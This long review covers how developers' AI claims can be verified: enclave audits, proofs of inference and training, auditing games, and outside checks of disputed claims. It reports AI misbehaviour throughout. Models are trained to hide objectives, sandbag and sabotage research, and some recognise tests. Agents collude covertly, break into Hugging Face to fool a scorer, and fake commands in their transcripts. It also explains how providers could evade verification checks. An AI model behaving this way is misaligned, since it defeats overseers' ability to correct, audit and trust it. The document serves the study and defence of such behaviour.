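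The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full model on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could deploy the full model and use the audit of the compressed model as an approximation. That might be acceptable for a test of politeness, but a test for dangerous knowledge would understate what the deployed model could do, even though every attestation was genuine.

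GPUs with built-in enclaves remove most of the overhead. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report a 2024 trial of such a GPU by OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). Neither Anthropic nor the institute risked real secrets, because GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's model and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call. Computation took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

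An evaluation involving real secrets followed in August 2026. Evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed Google model, without seeing its weights. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used prompts that no model had processed, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private set. Google DeepMind (2026) called this the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. NIST, the US standards institute, also plans to use OpenMined's software for evaluations.

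The evaluators could check slightly less than the term "double-blind" suggests. OpenMined's software lets each side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts call only approved functions that cannot send data out of the enclave. Google's code relied on its own functions, which would have taken too much work to replace, so the evaluators could not check all of it. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because building it requires private signing keys. Google also owned the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. The setup protected evaluators well against their questions accidentally entering Google's training data, but an evaluator that suspected Google of cheating would still have had to trust Google.

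Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit in enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each reader can rely on whichever one they trust. But one broken enclave would be enough to expose the weights and the questions.

If the enclave is sound and outsiders can inspect its software, an attested audit proves which model the auditor tested, that the test software ran as described, and that the score is correct. It also helps a little with completeness, because a developer that has never seen the questions can't run the test five times in private and submit the lowest score, although it can still choose which checkpoint to submit. But elicitation may be worse, because an auditor who receives only an overall score can't read the failed attempts to find out whether better prompts would have helped. The Gemini trial avoided this problem by letting AVERI's staff read the answers.

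### Checking the model that users get

A company that has passed an audit can save money by serving users something other than what was audited. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways to do this, including using a smaller model at busy times, storing weights less precisely, reducing the reasoning budget, and reusing an old answer to a similar question. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats the problem as deciding whether a provider is honest or has made a substitution. A verifier can wrongly accuse an honest provider (a false positive) or miss a real substitution (a false negative).

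An auditor can look for model substitution using only the text of the replies. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores each reply by how likely the claimed model is to write it, then counts the unusual ones. Suppose 5% of an honest provider's replies look unusual, 60% of a substitute's do, and the auditor raises an alarm at 18 or more out of 200. An honest provider would trigger the alarm about 1% of the time. A provider that secretly used a substitute for a tenth of its replies would trigger it about 83% of the time, which seems a good result for a test that takes few resources.

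But honest providers run the same model in different ways. If a harmless software update raised the share of unusual replies from 5% to 8%, the false-positive rate in this example would jump from 1% to about a third. *CertClaim* (2026) criticizes several earlier tests for comparing a service with the claimed model in just one configuration. API-TAIL sets its threshold using many legitimate configurations and adjusts for differences in how randomly providers' systems pick words. The method was tried on 143,955 replies from real services, including 26 honest services. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees. According to the paper, other tests that allowed for the same variation had no power to detect a 10% substitution with 200 requests.

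API-TAIL needs a copy of the claimed model to calculate how likely each reply is, so the public can use it on open models but not on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable. More precise methods compare traces of the model's internal calculations, but Song points out that they require the weights, the full prompt and the random seed, which customers of a closed service never have. A regulator might obtain these, but everyone else needs the provider to supply evidence.

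Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) proposes that a provider commit to a model and prove cryptographically that the model produced each reply. The company suggests that such proofs could also help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. South and colleagues had already observed that a provider can reply immediately and prove later, and that users could challenge a random sample of replies. If 10% of replies did not come from the committed model, and the provider could not predict which replies users would challenge, 29 challenges would expose the substitution with 95% probability. If a proof costs 90 times as much to produce as a reply, proving one reply in a thousand would add 9% to the provider's computing bill.

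The model inside the proof usually differs slightly from the model that companies serve. Providers run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds its results, and the rounding varies with the hardware and with how many requests the hardware handles at once. Proof systems such as FlashProve and Sable use exact whole-number versions of the models. Sable's version chose the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original 86.3% of the time. If the mismatches were independent, only about 23% of ten-token replies would match completely, so an honest provider that served the original model would fail most challenges.

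Solberg's solution is to have the provider serve the whole-number version. This lowers quality modestly. The two models Solberg tested that way scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard benchmarks. Song would leave the service unchanged. The provider commits to a record of its actual calculation, and the proof covers a random sample of steps, each of which must be correct to within a rounding tolerance. Under Song's default settings, a provider that fakes just under half of the work can go undetected, and stricter settings require more resources.

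| Share of the work a provider could fake without reliable detection | Samples per reply | Proving cost |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 50% | 315 | 1 |
| Just under 30% | 615 | 1.95 times |
| Just under 20% | 981 | 3.1 times |
| Just under 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

The 315 samples come from three pools of 105. A provider that faked half of one pool would pass all its checks with a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. Song aims for a probability this low because a dishonest provider could keep generating proofs in private until one passed. Even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, the chance of success would be only about one in two trillion. Song defends the 50% threshold by arguing that realistic cheating is crude. Routing a reply to a cheaper model, for instance, makes every step wrong. A provider that mixed in a substitute for 49% of the text would still go undetected.

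The evidence on false positives is encouraging. In trials with five models, Song's tolerances rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of the main calculations. If errors are independent, this result rules out a false-positive rate above about 1.6 per million blocks. But with 315 samples per reply, that rate would still mean a false accusation in about one reply in 2,000, far above Song's target of about one in a million. The full proof is also at an early stage. It took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion weights, and Song has not yet shown that the fastest version reveals nothing about the weights.

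Proofs about weights can show whether the deployed model is the one that was tested and whether it has changed since, at least for the replies that users check. They don't cover safeguards outside the weights, so a customer could not tell from a matching hash whether it was using Fable or Mythos. Song leaves external classifiers out of the first version. An enclave can cover more, because it can attest to everything running inside it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that publishes which versions of the model, software and standing instructions it has approved. If the classifiers ran in the same enclave, an attestation could include them.

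### Proving which training run produced a model

Some claims are about how a model was trained, such as what data or how much compute the developer used. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) proposes that developers keep a training log that someone else can replay. The log contains checkpoints, a record of the data used between them, hashes of that data and the training settings. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes how a verifier would load one checkpoint, train it on the listed data and compare the result with the next checkpoint. The verifier would reject the log if the difference were large, but would accept small differences because rounding varies during training.

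Replaying the whole log would take as much computation as the original training, so a verifier would normally replay a sample. If a log had 1,000 segments and 10 were false, replaying 50 at random would find at least one of them about 40% of the time. The log also needs a lot of storage, since a thousand checkpoints of a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, would fill two million gigabytes. Developers may also refuse to hand over a log that contains their weights and methods.

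Researchers soon found that a dishonest developer could forge early proofs of learning with little compute, as *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) showed.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, responded with a broader idea, proof-of-training-data, which covers any procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier of the data that produced a set of weights. One of their tools requires the developer to commit to the random seed before training, so that it can't pick a convenient one afterwards. Another relies on models temporarily fitting recent training data unusually well. If the training log lists a document just before a checkpoint, that checkpoint should predict the document better than it otherwise would. In their experiments, these checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including every attack then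 published against proof-of-learning.

Newer work tries to keep the training record secret as well. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to the training of language models with between 0.125 and 13 billion weights. For a challenge on 512 fragments of text, proving the operations the scheme covers took between 15.7 and 130.6 seconds. Proving time grew much more slowly than model size. Even so, at 130.6 seconds per challenge, covering a training run of a trillion fragments one challenge at a time would take about 8,000 years, so any practical scheme would have to rely on spot checks.

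A sound proof of training would show whether a developer's claims about a model's training data and computation are true. It could also make a low score on the hacking test easier to interpret, because a complete record would show whether the developer had trained the model to fail. The record would also show whether a suspiciously high score followed training on the answers. However, it covers only the run that produced one set of weights, and ruling out other runs would require monitoring whole data centres.

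## Experiments on whether auditors find a planted problem

Cryptographic proofs and secure enclaves can show that an auditor tested the right model, but not that the auditor would have noticed a fault in it. An ordinary audit can't show this either, because when an auditor finds nothing, often nobody learns whether the model was sound or the auditor missed something. Researchers therefore train a model to have a particular fault and ask auditors, who don't know what the fault is, to find it.

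In these auditing games, a red team prepares the models and a blue team investigates them. The organisers know which models have a planted fault, so they can measure how often auditors find it and, if they include some clean models, how often auditors wrongly report a fault in one. They can also vary the auditors' access. Auditors with black-box access see only what a model writes, while those with white-box access can examine its weights or its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

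### A model with a secret objective

Much of the later work builds on a game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model was a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it expected a reward model to score highly. (A reward model is a program that grades another model's answers during training.)

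*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the red team instilled this objective. The team first trained the model on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes that include chocolate, but others were not, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The team then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences while concealing that it was doing so. An auditor might therefore notice that the model adds chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong, but not discover why.

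*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found its hidden objective. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) notes that asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions, though tools that read its activations could recover it. The game showed that people can uncover a motive a model has learned to hide, but it gives little indication of how often they would, because three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 20% to 99%.

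### AI systems as auditors

Researchers can estimate an AI agent's success rate by running it on the same game many times, whereas a human team can play only once because it then knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that found the hidden objective in the same game in 13% of its attempts. It tended to fixate on its early guesses. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%, roughly the chance that at least one of four independent attempts would succeed (1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43). The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so these figures may overstate its ability.

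Anthropic built two other agents. One wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had specified, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying, and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. But it also produced many transcripts that were only potentially concerning, which a person had to read.

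To test whether such results depended on one unusual model, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, some flattered every user, and others subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. Most of the methods the researchers used to train the models not to confess worked well, so the models rarely admitted to anything. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

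| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and reports from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat and batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and batches of answers whose opening words were already written | 51.6% |
| Chat and a change to the activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The two most successful tools in the table are black-box methods, though they need more control over the model's input than a chat window provides. The honesty tool backfired because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these. Results also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the model. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

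The scoring behind all these rates was lenient, because the agent submitted ten guesses and needed only one to be correct. In a real audit, the other nine would be false accusations that somebody had to investigate.

### Models that underperform on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute made its auditors' task harder by including harmless models that the red team had designed to look suspicious. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the blue team audited five models, two of which scored below their real ability on certain tests. The blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations. It identified one of the underperforming models, missed the other, and wrongly accused all three harmless ones. Tossing a coin for each model would have classified 2.5 of the five correctly on average.

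The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It caught the model it had missed, but its total rose only to two out of five.

Training was much better at restoring models' full performance than at detecting which models were holding back. A single correct example from the test was enough to restore the full performance of every underperforming model. But training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a higher score afterward did not show that a model had been holding back. Training is still useful for checking a claim that a model scores under 20% on a hacking test, because the claim is about the model's ability, not whether it was holding back. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* cautions that the method may not suit open-ended tasks, where it is hard to demonstrate a perfect answer. The game also had only one blue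 team and a small number of models, so it can't establish error rates.

### Looking for sabotage

Anthropic uses its existing models to help develop new ones, which would be dangerous if a model tried to undermine the work. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the company's own audit would catch such a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and added two versions without this training. A human auditor had two hours to study the results of about 2,100 automated test conversations. He classified all five models correctly, which would happen by chance about one time in 32.

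The AI auditor's summary and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded damning incidents in individual conversations with the other two, but these were lost when it averaged and summarised thousands of transcripts. The human found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide, so the result is reassuring about blatant sabotage but is much weaker evidence that auditors would catch careful sabotage.

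A larger study, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, November 2026), tested whether auditors could detect careful sabotage. A human expert played a treacherous AI researcher. The expert carried out ten safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 further versions with flaws meant to reverse the main conclusion. The 25 human auditors had 90 minutes per project, with access to its full record and two AI-written audits, and could run their own experiments.

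The human auditors' ratings ranked a sabotaged project as more suspicious than an honest one 59% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. The auditors fully identified 17% of the planted flaws they encountered. Of the 33 flaws, 16 were not even partially identified by any human auditor. The best AI auditors probably did better, although they could not run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked the projects correctly 73% of the time and fully identified 32% of the flaws. GPT-6 Astra's figures were 74% and 26%.

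At one threshold for raising an alarm, the human auditors caught 51% of sabotaged projects and flagged 31% of honest ones. They knew that each project had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. If 1% of projects contained sabotage, auditors with the same error rates would flag about 60 honest projects for every sabotaged one they caught.

The expert already knew the honest result of each experiment, an advantage that a real saboteur might lack. The study still exposes a weakness in checking even honest developers' claims. As AI systems take over more of the research behind a system card, a developer could faithfully report findings that are wrong, and an outsider with every record might not notice.

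### What deeper access adds

Access to training data has made some of the clearest differences to whether auditors find a planted problem. Lamerton and Roger trained small models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, to favour a particular politician. The models did this by encouraging users who held certain extreme views to act on them. None of five black-box methods exposed this loyalty when the auditors did not know which politician it favoured. Even when they knew the politician's name, no method succeeded more than 17% of the time. But when an AI monitor read 100 random examples from a training set in which one in eight had been planted, five of the seven it rated most worrying were planted. With one planted example in 32, the monitor gave its top rating to three examples, one of them planted. That is enough to start an investigation, provided the developer hands over the real data.

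Giving auditors more data does not always help. In the game with the fictional Oxford study, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI auditors did better with only the text from the first stage of training than with all the training data. Auditors who had everything mostly searched the later stages, where they expected to find the cause. Auditors who had only the first-stage text soon came across the Oxford documents.

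Auditors who lack a model's training data can partly make up for it by examining the model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. A more accurate reconstruction implies that the description contains more information about the activation. AI auditors with this tool sometimes found the hidden objective without seeing any training data, which earlier tools did not reliably allow. Dubach (2026) puts their success rate at 12–15% in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, four to five times that of the comparison agents. The rate is still low, and the descriptions sometimes contain invented details.

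In AuditBench, white-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest type of model. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered it by three to four percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often failed to use good evidence they had. One tool pointed to competitive programming problems in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions. Access therefore helps an auditor less if they lack the time or skill to use it.

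Permission to train a model is another form of deeper access, and evidence beyond the Institute's game also suggests that it helps auditors. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that light training on a small, fixed set of examples brought out hidden behaviours in controlled settings, even when the auditor did not know what triggered them. Nobody has yet compared this method thoroughly with the alternatives.

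Outputs alone can be enough to find a flaw in a simple system. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted flaws in 24 small models that predict outcomes for stroke patients from 25 facts about each patient. GPT-6 Astra could only query the models, yet it found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. It also reported many other problems. Of the reports that a program could check, 60% failed, mostly because the effect was real but too small to count. An auditor can explore 25 inputs fairly systematically, but a language model accepts far too many possible inputs for that, and a hidden behaviour may appear in very few of them.

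### Models that recognise a test

Another weakness of black-box testing is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examines this in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). In a joint project with OpenAI, it edited the written reasoning of o3, an earlier OpenAI model. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 suspected a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor who could see only the model's answers could not have run this experiment.

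A model may also recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that the engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one run it declined to do so, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of such awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never voiced suspicion. The researchers can't confirm what the model believed, and they use these rates to compare tests, not to estimate how often it knew it was being tested.

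Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators need a model's raw reasoning, its activations, permission to fine-tune it, and versions with weaker safeguards. It recommends that developers give outside evaluators the same access as their own testers by default, and let them suppress a model's awareness of tests where the developer can do so. Apollo tests models for the leading developers and would benefit from this policy, but the government-run AI Security Institute also found that the most promising methods need more access than outsiders often get.

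Developers have security reasons for not letting auditors fine-tune a model or read its raw reasoning. Someone who can fine-tune a model may be able to train away its refusals, and a rival could learn from its raw reasoning. Apollo argues that isolated testing environments could protect these secrets, though it leaves the details to future research. A developer could also run the fine-tuning itself and send the auditor the results, but the auditor would have to trust the developer to do it properly.

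### From planted faults to real ones

Planted faults may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small and fairly recognisable part of a model, whereas a fault that arises during ordinary training may be more diffuse. But some planted faults could be harder to find than natural ones. The Institute's red team trained its models specifically to fool auditors, whereas a model that had to work out for itself when to underperform might reveal this in its reasoning. Success rates in auditing games could therefore overstate or understate how often auditors would find real faults, and no one has a large enough collection of known natural faults to determine which.

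Most of the models were also well behind the frontier. AuditBench and the Institute's game both used Llama 3.3 70B, and Lamerton and Roger's models were even smaller. A more capable model might hide a fault better, although Fable 5.1's results suggest that stronger AI auditors might partly compensate.

The games also rely on cooperation that a suspicious regulator or rival state could not count on. The organisers gave the auditors the real models and, where the rules allowed, the real training data or research records. A developer with something to hide could submit a different model or delete incriminating documents. Checks on the model's identity could expose a substitution, but an auditor would need a trustworthy record of the training run to detect a deletion.

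## Published claims that outsiders later checked

When outsiders check a claim that a developer has already published, nobody knows the correct answer in advance, unlike in an auditing game, where the organisers know which model has the fault. The outsiders' result can differ from the developer's for several reasons. The developer may have made an error, as OpenAI did when a misconfigured test gave it the wrong health scores for GPT-6 Astra. The two sides may have tested under different conditions, so that both figures are right. The developer may have published true results and left out others. It may also have meant to deceive, but even a large gap between the two scores is weak evidence of deceit, which depends on what people in the company knew and intended.

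### The Llama 4 model behind the ranking

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard also known as Chatbot Arena. That score put Maverick in second place. Visitors to LMArena type a request, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena converts the votes into scores, adjusting for the strength of each model's opponents.

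The score belonged to a different version of Maverick. Meta attributed it to "an experimental chat version", but in a sentence about Maverick's performance relative to its cost. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reported that attentive testers noticed the mismatch. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, in which the ranked version wrote long, heavily formatted replies with frequent emoticons. LMArena also changed its rules and wrote, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

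The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the downloadable version came 32nd. That rank makes the model look worse than it was, because many models had almost the same score and some widely used Anthropic models ranked below older systems. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of the 101 models then on Epoch's own capability index. Meta's claim clearly failed on only one of the seven parts set out earlier, because the model tested was not the model deployed. Nobody showed that the score of 1417 was wrong for the version tested.

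Artificial Analysis, one of the outside testers, had mistakenly rejected multiple-choice answers that Llama 4 phrased as "The best answer is A". After it began accepting them, its index score for Scout, a smaller Llama 4 model, rose from 36 to 43, while the score for Maverick, a larger one, rose only from 49 to 50. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the uneven results on services that had not yet set up the models properly. He also denied the more serious allegation that Meta had trained the models on test questions.

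The strongest evidence about intent came in January 2026 from Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist. He told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's summary of the interview, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun had fallen out with Meta's leadership and, by his own account, had almost no involvement with its language models after the first Llama. His remarks support the view that Meta chose the leaderboard version deliberately, but not the allegation about test questions.

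### Choosing the best of 27

Meta had also entered many other versions of its models on the leaderboard without naming them. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled contests on LMArena from January to March 2025 and found that the site let some developers test several models privately and publish only the score they preferred. They counted 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none.

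Publishing only the best score from several versions of a model inflates the result even if the versions are equally good, because the top scorer may just have been the luckiest with voters. To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was about 21 points either way. With that margin, the best score among 27 identical copies would be about 21 points too high on average.

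Versions that really differ give a wider range of scores to choose from. Two variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models ranked between them. The paper's simulations are less reliable for judging the size of the effect, because the simulated gain is about 100 points from 10 variants in one part of the paper and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

Private entries also gave developers more of the visitors' requests to train on. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of leaderboard data in a model's training material from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. The gain on other tasks was limited, so a developer could improve its ranking without making its model much better overall.

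Singh and colleagues never saw the scores of Meta's private entries, so they showed only that the rules allowed Meta to publish the best of 27, not that it did. The paper discloses that several of the researchers also worked for Cohere, a competitor with its own models on the leaderboard. The experiment with identical copies is still persuasive, because the effect follows from basic statistics. The paper recommends that LMArena limit how many private versions a developer can test, perhaps to three at a time, and publish every score permanently, which would make the record complete.

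### Two scores for o3

FrontierMath is a collection of mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its then-unreleased model o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems. Most rival models scored around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. On 18 April 2025 Epoch published its own result of about 10% for o3.

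Chance is not a good explanation for the gap between OpenAI's 25% score for o3 and Epoch AI's 10%. A score of 25% on 180 problems has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 32%, while 10% on 290 problems gives about 7% to 14%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better scaffolding, let the model compute for longer, or run it on an earlier set of 180 problems rather than Epoch's 290. The change of problems would probably not explain the gap by itself. If o3 had solved 45 of the original 180 and all of those were still in the larger set, it would have scored at least about 16% there, even if it had failed every new problem.

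The model had also changed. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes the ARC Prize Foundation, which tested o3 before its release, as saying the public version was a different model "tuned for chat/product use". The foundation also said every released version was smaller than the one it had tested. OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, but the higher figure got more attention.

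These differences could account for much of the gap, though nobody has published an experiment that separates their effects. OpenAI's smaller o3-mini shows a similar gap. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's score of 32%, from a run in which the model could use a programming tool, with Epoch's 11%. Two gaps in the same direction suggest a lasting difference in method more than a one-off mistake. The December score may have accurately measured what an unreleased model could do with a lot of computing, but it was a poor guide to how the released model would perform.

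OpenAI's involvement in FrontierMath made the company's score harder to trust. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see all but a 50-question holdout set. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this involvement publicly, and did not have it when it announced the benchmark in November 2024. The agreement let Epoch tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but many of them did not know the details, and Epoch accepts that it should have told them more systematically. OpenAI could have trained on the problems it had access to, but the gap in scores is not evidence that it did, because the other differences could have produced the same gap.

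The test also had errors in 42% of its problems, which Epoch AI addressed in an update released in June 2026. Both o3 scores came from the uncorrected version. If a reference answer was wrong, the grader could have marked a correct answer wrong, so even an independent rerun under identical conditions could have reproduced a misleading score.

### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

The Llama and o3 disputes were about test scores, which outsiders could at least try to reproduce. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. No one could rerun the incident, so outsiders needed OpenAI's records to check the company's account of it.

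OpenAI let in two investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety research group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms, which let the investigators address seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why, for the period from 26 June to 13 July. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company invited them back twice. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning.

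The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had communicated through a message board they improvised in a system for installing software packages. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, people had previously believed that only one or two agents were responsible.

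The investigation also changed the explanation of the agents' motive. OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the benchmark's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated the hidden strings they were supposed to capture, so they hardly needed solutions. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a string obtained by cheating. Their main reason for attacking Hugging Face seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

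OpenAI's first account was right about the break-in but mostly wrong about the reason for it. An early mistake is the simplest explanation, since the company was still investigating and the corrected account makes it look hardly any better.

The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained commands that an agent had only pretended to run. The investigators found small, obvious tests of the technique but could not rule out subtler cases. A developer could therefore hand over its records in good faith and still mislead an auditor, if its own agents had falsified them.

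The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. It sometimes overlooked data or invented differences between datasets, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators checked what they could but expected some errors to remain. OpenAI supplied roughly $400,000 in computing credits for this work, and METR took no payment.

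The investigators could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. They also couldn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or check its separate published report. Platformer points out that they did not examine events between 13 and 19 July, when, by OpenAI's own account, agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters.

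OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state at the start that, except where noted, it redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some drafting and editing decisions. Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a version posted on the forum LessWrong, objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. One argued that nobody should call the report independent. The criticism is strongest for the questions OpenAI excluded. On the questions it allowed, the investigators published findings that were worse for the company than people had previously believed.

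### A claim that held up

The same investigation confirmed OpenAI's claim that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. OpenAI had given this as its reason for ending the period under investigation on that date, but an early end date could also have hidden a longer attack. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents' access that day, and the transcripts supported this. The confirmation is fairly strong because part of it came from the victim, which had no obvious reason to protect OpenAI. It covers only attacks on Hugging Face, not what the agents did elsewhere.

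The investigators also tested whether OpenAI had given them a nearly complete set of transcripts. OpenAI had first given them about 285, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they complained about gaps, the company used a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had. The investigators then picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the set for the agent that had written each one. If a tenth of the messages had come from agents missing from the set, they would have expected to find no match for about ten.

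The investigators concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Many transcripts had small gaps, partly because the agents' computing environments had been reset, so the set covered slightly more than 90% of the activity on the board. The check was possible because the board and the transcripts recorded the same events separately. However, OpenAI supplied both, and agents had gained control of the system that held the board before the company copied it. The investigators thought it unlikely that anyone had altered the messages in a way that mattered, but they could not rule it out.

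Other claims from 2026 were easier to confirm. Szeider's reading of OpenAI's proof against the Exponential Time Hypothesis supported the company's claim. SecureBio's virology score for GPT-6 Astra, near 58%, was between OpenAI's two figures. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* now includes unsolved problems with programs that can check a proposed solution. Epoch charges for access to these programs but commits to offering it to everyone on the same basis. As far as the solution itself is concerned, a developer can't gain much by exaggerating how it solved the problem.

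### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

The public record includes only claims that someone was able to check and chose to, so these cases are not a sound basis for estimating what share of all developers' claims are false. Suppose developers publish 1,000 claims, of which 50 are misleading. Outsiders have the means to check 200, and they pick the 20 that look most suspicious. If 10 of those are misleading, the failure rate among checked claims is 50%, although only 5% of all the claims were misleading. Selection can also make the failure rate too low. If developers decide which claims outsiders may examine, they can offer 20 that they know to be sound, and every check will succeed.

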